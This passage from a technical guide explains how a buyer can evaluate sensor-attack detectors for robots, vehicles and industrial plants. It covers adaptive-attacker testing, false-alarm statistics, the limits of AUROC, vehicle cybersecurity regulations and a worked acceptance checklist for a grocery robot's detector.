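The researchers could let a tank overflow because their testbed had drains. But they simulated a stealthy attack on the pumps, because switching the pumps on and off rapidly would have damaged them. They were surprised to find in simulation that the choice of control algorithm strongly affected how much harm an attacker could do. A simulation with a simplified controller can therefore produce wrong results, so the buyer should ask for one that runs the actual learned controller.

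Urbina and colleagues classify a testbed as a simulation if its physical process runs on a computer, even if the control hardware is real. A simulation can underestimate the harm an attack does, as one did when Lu, Chen and colleagues attacked robot models with projected light.

An operator needs about 90 days without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector averages no more than one a month. If one false alarm occurs, the requirement rises to about 142 days in total. The test period should also cover the rare states and seasons that a baseline tends to miss. The operator can collect this evidence by running the detector alongside the existing system without acting on its alarms.

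### Running an adaptive test

An adaptive test measures what an attacker can do with full knowledge of the detector. Keeping the detector secret may slow a real attacker, but the buyer can't measure by how much or know when the detector is no longer secret.

1. Freeze the detector, its threshold and the machine's response to an alarm. If the supplier changes any of them, the test starts again.
2. Give the testers the model, the training data, the alarm rule and the threshold, along with the access that the threat list assumes. An attacker who can only shine a laser at the lidar shouldn't be able to edit the wheel readings.
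3. Define harm in physical units, such as metres off course or degrees above a safe temperature.
4. Search for the attack *a* that maximises *H*(*a*) − λ*E*(*a*). Here *H* is the harm done before the machine reaches a safe state, *E* is how far the detector's statistic rises above its threshold, and λ is the weight on staying hidden.
5. Repeat the search with different values of λ, and again for every threshold under consideration.
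6. Run the resulting attacks against the complete machine, and report the harm and the alarm rate for each.

The attacker ignores the detector when λ, the weight on avoiding detection, is zero, and never sets it off when λ is very large. Both settings are worth testing, but the worst attack may lie between them, because an attacker may not mind an alarm that comes too late to prevent damage. Tests that report only detection rates or count only undetected attacks miss this. The search has to consider damage and detection together, as Chebolu and colleagues did when they looked for blind spots.

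A failed search is weak evidence that the detector is safe. The testers may have used a poor optimiser, or the alarm rule may have jumps that an optimiser handles badly. If the search is working, the optimised attack should do more harm than random ones, and an attacker who controls more sensors should do at least as much harm as one who controls fewer. If either is untrue, the testers should try another method.

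Testing can also continue while the supplier improves the detector. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) alternated between generating attacks and retraining the detector on the data it had misclassified. They used more than 600 attacks in total, on a simulated chemical plant and a real robot arm that stacks blocks. The final detector identified 89 of 103 test attacks on the plant and 38 of 44 on the arm, about 86% for each.

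Those attacks were varied but not adaptive in the sense used here. The search favoured attacks that a model predicted would make the system unsafe, and did not reward staying below the detector's threshold. An attacker who also optimised for evasion might do better. After any such retraining, the buyer needs a new round of attacks that the supplier hasn't seen.

### Why a high AUROC on single frames is not enough

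A camera detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 on single frames even if 1% of attacked frames score below every clean frame, provided the other 99% score above every clean frame. An attacker who picks attacks at random will seldom produce one of the low-scoring frames, but an attacker who knows the detector will produce only those.

The score also leaves out timing. If an attack lasts 500 frames and the detector misses only the first 15, it catches 97% of the attacked frames. At 30 frames a second, those 15 frames last half a second, which may be long enough for a robot arm to hit someone's hand. Missing 15 frames scattered through the attack would give the same score but could cause no harm.

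Recorded frames also show only what the camera saw on the original run. In a closed loop, false frames and the robot's response to an alarm both change how the robot moves, so the detector has to check views that weren't in the recording.

The closed-loop test should therefore count outcomes, such as collisions and unnecessary stops, both with and without the detector and its response switched on. It also needs enough runs. If 30 attacked runs end without a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 runs without a collision.

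### What the vehicle cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 sets cybersecurity conditions for approving new types of cars, vans, trucks and buses. It has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Its annex of threats includes replacing an authorised sensor with an unauthorised one and manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex also lists interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and spoofed satellite navigation messages.

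The manufacturer has to consider these threats in a risk assessment, take proportionate measures against the risks it finds, and test those measures before approval. The vehicle type must also have measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks. But the regulation sets no minimum detection rate, no limit on false alarms and no specific test for falsified sensor data. The standard measures it lists include verifying the authenticity of incoming messages and preventing unauthorised access. These don't stop a laser attack from the roadside, because it sends no message and needs no access. The annex also has no entry for printed patches.

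ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that many manufacturers use to organise this work, requires them to identify what an attacker could damage, trace possible attack paths, rate the impact and feasibility of each, and decide how to treat the risk. They must then verify and validate the result and keep monitoring for new threats. The standard prescribes no particular technology and has no separate requirement for sensor manipulation, so the manufacturer's risk assessment determines whether a car's lidar needs a spoofing check.

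A buyer can use either document to ask for that assessment and the related test results. Approval by itself doesn't show that anyone tested a detector against an adaptive attacker. The UN regulation doesn't cover pavement robots, drones or water plants.

### An acceptance checklist, applied to one detector

Suppose a supplier offers a detector for the grocery robot from the threat list. Ten times a second, it checks whether the motion in the camera image matches the wheel sensor readings, and it stops the robot if it doesn't. The front page of the supplier's report gives an AUROC of 0.99, an F1 of 0.97, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and no collisions in 20 attacked runs.

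An appendix gives the counts. The test recording has 100,000 frames, including 40 attacks of 500 frames each. The detector flagged 8,000 of the 20,000 attacked frames and 80 of the normal ones, and it detected 38 of the 40 attacks. The F1 is therefore 0.57 without point adjustment and 0.97 with it.

The buyer also commissioned an adaptive test with 20 runs at each of three settings. The robot's normal path is 0.3 metres from the kerb.

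| Attacker's aim | Runs with an alarm | Largest deviation towards the road |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 20 of 20 | 0.2 m |
| Harm, with some weight on evasion | 9 of 20 | 0.9 m |
| Harm without any alarm | 0 of 20 | 0.7 m |

The buyer had written down the conditions for acceptance before opening the report.

| Check | Condition for acceptance | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Tests cover every attack on the threat list that the detector is meant to catch | Blur and ghost objects, but no gradual drift or late data | Fail |
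| Data split | Supplier separates training and test data by time and by whole attack | Supplier shuffled single frames | Fail |
| Threshold | Supplier sets it on normal data and freezes it before the test | Supplier picked the best F1 on the test attacks | Fail |
| Scores | Raw counts reproduce the headline scores without adjustment | F1 is 0.57, not 0.97 | Fail |
| Simple alternative | Detector beats a basic method on the same data | PCA scores 0.41 | Pass |
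| False alarms | At most one in an eight-hour day | About 288 | Fail |
| Delay | Alarm leaves enough time to stop | 0.3 seconds in the attacks it noticed | Pass |
| Closed loop | Collision rate below 1% at 95% confidence | No collisions in 20 runs, so the rate could be 14% | Not shown |
| Adaptive attacker | Deviation stays below 0.3 metres | 0.9 metres | Fail |
| Independence | Attacker who falsifies the camera can't also reach the wheel sensors | Wheel sensors have a separate, authenticated link | Pass |

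The supplier could correct the data split, the choice of threshold and the number of runs by repeating the tests properly. The false alarms and the adaptive attack are harder to fix, because raising the threshold far enough to cut false alarms from 288 a day to one would let the attacker push the robot even further towards the road. The buyer should reject the detector and ask for one that predicts camera movement more accurately or uses an alarm rule that adds up small errors over time.
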